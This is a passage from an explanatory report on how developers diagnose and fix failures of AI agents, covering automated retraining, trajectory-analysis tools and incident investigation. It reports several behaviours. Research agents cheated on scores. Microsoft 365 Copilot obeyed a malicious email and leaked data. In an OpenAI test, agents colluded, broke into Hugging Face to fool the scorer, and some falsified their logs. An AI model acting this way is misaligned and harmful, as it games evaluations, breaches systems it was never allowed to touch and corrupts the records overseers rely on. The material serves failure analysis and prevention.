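The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

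Hardly any of this required explaining why the models failed. For flattery and similar agreement with users, 98% of the proposed methods had the model learn from its own better answers. In one case, the agents did draw on an existing explanation of model internals. To stop models from complying with disguised harmful requests, they combined retraining with edits to a "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that earlier research had linked to refusing.

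The shop's developer could use the same approach on an agent that refuses angry customers. She writes several hundred pairs of requests that differ only in tone, and retrains the agent until it makes the same decision on both requests in each pair. She doesn't need to know where the model represents anger. But if all her angry customers swear, the agent may learn only to ignore swearing, and still refuse a customer who is sarcastic without swearing. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem. When the agents worked towards a single test, the result didn't generalise, so they used several tests from different sources.

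More varied tests reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the final methods came from those attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

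The search also can't start until somebody has a test for the failure. Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and that developers would then be confident in a model that is still unsafe. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate, because tests chosen beforehand determine whether a fix has worked. That is a good answer for failures that people already know how to measure. For those failures, the evidence for retraining is currently stronger than the evidence for editing a model's internals.

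Retraining to raise accuracy would not have helped with the pneumonia model, which was already highly accurate on its test patients. The test patients with asthma had received the same prompt treatment as those in the training data, so their low risk scores looked correct. A developer who kept retraining would have had no reason to remove the asthma effect and might have strengthened it. To write a test that the model would fail, she would have needed to know that the data lacked untreated asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues looked for the problem because they saw the odd graph.

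## How is the decisive mistake found in a long run by an AI agent?

A developer has to know which of an AI agent's behaviours to change before she can retrain it. If the agent took dozens of steps, she may at first know only that the result is wrong. She then has to search the **trajectory**, the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did.

The mistake behind a wrong result may have come much earlier in the run. An agent builds each step on the ones before it, so one false date can affect everything it writes afterwards. It also recovers from some of its mistakes, so a developer who finds one can't assume that it caused the wrong result. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure they could find in 44 unsuccessful runs of a system that browses the web and works with files. They counted 295, or nearly seven per run.

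### A refund in nine steps

Suppose the shop's agent handles our customer's return as follows. She has attached the courier's slip to her message.

1. The agent reads her message, which says that the goods came three weeks ago.
2. It finds her order number.
3. It opens the order record and takes the delivery date from it, 1 March.
4. It opens the returns policy and finds the 30-day limit.
5. It mistypes the order number while looking up the price, and opens another customer's order.
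6. It notices the wrong name and opens the right order.
7. It works out that 40 days have passed.
8. It writes a note that the return window has closed.
9. It refuses the refund.

The **decisive mistake** is the step whose correction would have let the run succeed. In this run it was step 3, where the agent relied on the record. If it had opened the courier's slip instead, it would have read 21 March, counted 20 days and paid. The mistake at step 5 is the easiest to spot, but the agent corrected it at step 6, and the run would have ended the same way without it.

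This definition doesn't always pick out a single step. Opening the slip at step 7 would also have saved the refund, and so would paying at step 9. Barke and colleagues choose the earliest candidate. They define the critical failure as the first unrecoverable one, but their annotators looked for the earliest failure from which the agent *did not* recover, which may be a different step. Our agent could still have opened the slip after step 3, but someone would have to run it again from step 4 to find out how likely that was.

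### Checking each step against rules

Finding the critical step by hand is slow. The annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, and 62.5 hours on all 170 runs in their collection. Barke and colleagues' program, AgentRx, gives most of the work to a language model:

1. It writes checks based on the agent's tools, the business's policies (if it has any) and what has happened in the run so far.
2. It applies each check to the steps it concerns, and logs every violation with the evidence.
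3. A model acting as judge reads the trajectory and the log. It names the critical step and assigns it to one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing information or departing from instructions.

In one example, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that counted the options in the product data and got a different number.

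The table shows how often the judge named exactly the step that the annotators had chosen, with and without the help of AgentRx.

| Kind of task | Median steps per run | Judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Faults in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

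Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved on a different, earlier method by 75% on average. Compared with the same judge used alone, it gained between 2 and 13 percentage points. On the longer runs, it still found the step the annotators had marked less than half the time.

In our refund example, a check that recounts the days would miss the mistake, because 40 is the correct count from 1 March. The date 21 March appears nowhere in the trajectory, since the agent never opened the slip. To catch this, AgentRx would need a check such as "open every attachment before refusing". In the tests, a third of the customer service runs also failed because the agent lacked information it needed at the time. In the two settings for which Barke and colleagues break down the results, the judge put none of these runs in the right category.

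A genuine violation can also mislead the judge if it is only a consequence of the real mistake. In one run, the agent planned its work as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. A safety filter blocked the agent at step 51, and AgentRx named the filter as the root cause. A developer who believed this might have loosened the filter, and the agent would still have lacked the document.

### Drawing how the errors spread

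Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, try to separate causes from consequences by drawing a graph. They distinguish three things that developers often call errors. An anomaly is an irregularity that did not contribute to the outcome, like the mistyped order number. An error is one that did contribute, and a failure is the bad outcome itself. Arrows show which errors caused or amplified others and which led to the failure. In the refund example, one arrow would run from the unchecked date at step 3 to the count at step 7, and another from the count to the refusal.

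The graph also includes a rating of whether fixing each error alone would prevent or greatly reduce the failure. Developers want to know this, but the rating is a model's estimate, and nobody reruns the task to confirm it.

To test programs that draw such graphs, Yang and colleagues built CEG-Bench, a set of 100 failed runs with reference graphs. One AI agent drafted each reference graph, a second program reviewed the run independently, and two agents then criticised the graph until neither objected. Yang and colleagues started with 150 runs and discarded those on which the agents never agreed, which may have been the hardest. Eight human experts also annotated the remaining 100 runs, and the reference graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 for similarity to the experts' annotations.

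The best program scored 51.6 when the comparison allowed for differences in wording. About 10 of those points came from dividing the run into steps and keeping the graph consistent, which nearly every program did perfectly. When the comparison required exact matches, the best score was 20.5, and for the arrows from one error to another it was 2.0. The best program used the same Claude model that had drafted the references, which may have favoured it. So such a graph isn't a reliable way to show how an error spread.

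Yang and colleagues then gave the original agent a second attempt at each task, with a message based on the reference graph. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Message before the second attempt | Customer service (36 tasks) | Web research (29) | Coding (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general note to try again | 77.8% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| What was wrong with the result | 91.7% | 10.3% | 17.1% |
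| The errors that led to it | 80.6% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| Only the errors most worth fixing | 83.3% | 17.2% | 8.6% |

In customer service, the agent succeeded on 28 of 36 tasks after a general note that contained no diagnosis. Naming the errors raised this to 29, and naming the bad result raised it to 33. Without the general note for comparison, all 29 successes would have looked like evidence for the diagnosis. On the coding tasks, the narrowest message did worse than the general note, but by only two tasks. Yang and colleagues describe these results as directional rather than conclusive.

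### Running it again from the chosen step

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the comparison with an undiagnosed retry into the score. Their method needs a simulated world that a computer can restore to any earlier state. A diagnosing model reads the whole failed run, chooses one step and supplies one action to replace what the agent did there. Then the replay begins:

1. The computer restores the world to its state just before the chosen step.
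2. It carries out the replacement action and shows the agent the result.
3. The same agent continues alone to the end. The computer repeats this five times.
4. It does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The diagnosing model's score is the difference:

causal repair = share of successes after the replacement − share of successes after the original action

The second share works like the placebo group in a drug trial, because it accounts for the successes that would have happened anyway. Suppose replaying the refund gave these results.

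| Replacement | Successes after it | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: open the courier's slip | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 5: type the right order number | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Step 9: pay the refund | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 points |

In the one run that succeeded after the original step 3, the agent happened to open the slip later. No run can succeed after the original step 9, because repeating that last action repeats the outcome.

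Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The agents in these runs did back-office work for a simulated online retailer, paying compensation for late parcels or handling product recalls. The models' scores ranged from +32.3 to +51.3 points, and no model was significantly better than any other after correction for the number of comparisons. As a placebo, runs were restarted at a random step with nothing changed, and 27.7% succeeded. Without the placebo, the scores would have credited the models with many successes that were due to luck.

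One run shows how replay can separate diagnoses that look alike. In 44 steps, an agent had paid a customer several refunds, but its email to him was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five after the original email. Another model changed step 42, raising a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five attempts with the original refund. Three more models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up an order it had skipped. The agent then succeeded in three of five attempts for two of these models and one of five for the third, compared with none after the original action.

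### What replay adds to a label

A label records where an annotator thinks the run went wrong. A diagnosing model can match the label and still propose a useless correction, or it can choose another step and propose a correction that works. In our example, an annotator who had labelled step 3 would mark a diagnosis of step 9 as wrong, even though paying at step 9 gets the customer her money.

Scoring answers against labels also rewards guessing. Naagarajan and Streif, cited by Canale and Soulis, found that always naming the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases in existing collections. When Canale and Soulis made one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, always choose the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

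They also ranked the models by how often each chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure and eighth on causal repair. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repair ranking is unstable. When Canale and Soulis split the runs into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at only 0.47 on average.

### What a successful replay leaves open

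Chance still affects a single diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis had one model diagnose all the runs a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on each run changed by 21 points on average. A developer with one failed run should therefore get several diagnoses and replay each one more than five times.

A replacement that doesn't work is also ambiguous. If the agent read a false date and lacked permission to pay, correcting only one problem would not change the outcome, though both diagnoses would be true. The models' average causal repair was 13.4 points on runs that had gone wrong in three or more ways and 73.5 on runs where the agent had only left out a refund and an email or part of one. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model.

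Even when a replacement works, its explanation may be false, because the score doesn't depend on what the diagnosing model writes about the cause. In our example, paying at step 9 scores highest, but the manager would learn nothing about the date from it.

More importantly for prevention, replay restores the environment as it was, including the false record. After each successful repair to our refund run, the order record still contains 1 March and the software still requires a delivery date before it prints a label. The simulated retailer has a similar problem because an outdated compensation policy is filed beside the current one. A diagnosing model can make the agent read the current policy, but it can't delete the outdated one, because it can use only the agent's tools and none of them deletes documents. To test prevention, the developer has to change the files or the software, then run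 the agent from the beginning on this task and others.

Diagnosing models also have information that a supervisor lacks, namely that the run failed. In a second test, models watched runs in progress and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved 30.6 points this way, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. It tended to intervene early by having the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The three other models that Canale and Soulis tested both ways showed no clear difference.

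Two-thirds of the 62 runs came from one small agent, so the scores may not hold for other agents. The method also requires that someone can restore the agent's environment to an earlier state. A real shop can't unsend an email or take back a refund to see what the agent would have done otherwise.

### Evidence after a real incident

When an agent has already done harm, investigators have to work mostly from records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other industries where accidents can do serious harm, and divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable lapses in noticing, understanding,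 deciding or acting, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

In one example, a customer service agent usually gives personal advice based on a customer's order history, but gives general advice when it reaches a limit on how often it can look up orders. Somebody who read only the conversation might conclude that the agent had ignored the history and needed retraining. Somebody who read the tool's error log would see that the agent needed a higher limit.

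Ezell and colleagues therefore list the evidence that developers and businesses should keep. The last column applies their list to the refund.

| Evidence | What it includes | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, messages, tool results, written reasoning, actions | Did the agent open the courier's slip? |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, record of changes | Did such refusals begin after an update? |
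| Tool information | Permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after | Was the courier's website down that day? |

Investigators often can't get this evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include an agent's logs. Developers may also have deleted the logs. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. If our customer took the shop to court after three months, it might be impossible to show what the agent had read. But logs contain private information, so keeping all of them would also be a problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting edited logs in the incident report, storing complete ones for a limited period, and extending that period for risky uses or when an investigation begins.

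Their main case shows what is lost without the logs. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public information doesn't settle why Copilot obeyed. It may have mistaken the email's hidden instructions for its user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. In the first case a developer would work on helping it tell the two apart, but in the second that would achieve little. (Ezell and colleagues propose their framework without testing whether investigators who use it reach better conclusions.)

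### What the agents were after

Investigators had far more evidence about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

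METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many of them had tasks that an unintended flaw in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they thought the answers alone would not be enough.

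This finding about motive changes the remedy. Better protection for the answers would have done little, because the agents already had them. Their belief about the scoring program was false, since OpenAI had not set up any such check, as METR understands it. With the clerk, correcting a false belief was enough to get the customer her refund. Here it might have removed the reason for the attack, but the agents could then have handed in their illegitimate answers and passed. The fault lay in what they were trying to do, so it would make more sense to remove the impossible tasks, let agents report that a task is impossible without penalty, and look for anything in training that rewarded cheating. Whatever the motive, OpenAI would also need to isolate its agents better. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so it provides no evidence on whether any of these would work.

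Naming one decisive step would also be hard. The main message board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. But agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so without that request they would probably have gathered somewhere else. In groups of agents, the problem may lie in how they interact. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) record which message triggered which agent, because lost or duplicated work is hard to trace from the final result alone.

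METR based its conclusion about motive partly on the agents' private reasoning, which might not have been faithful, and partly on their activity. For about a day and a half before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into ways of fooling the scoring process. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But only three people investigated, they spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale, so even an activity log can mislead an investigator if the agent can alter it.

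Some of the most important questions for prevention are still open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address its causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.
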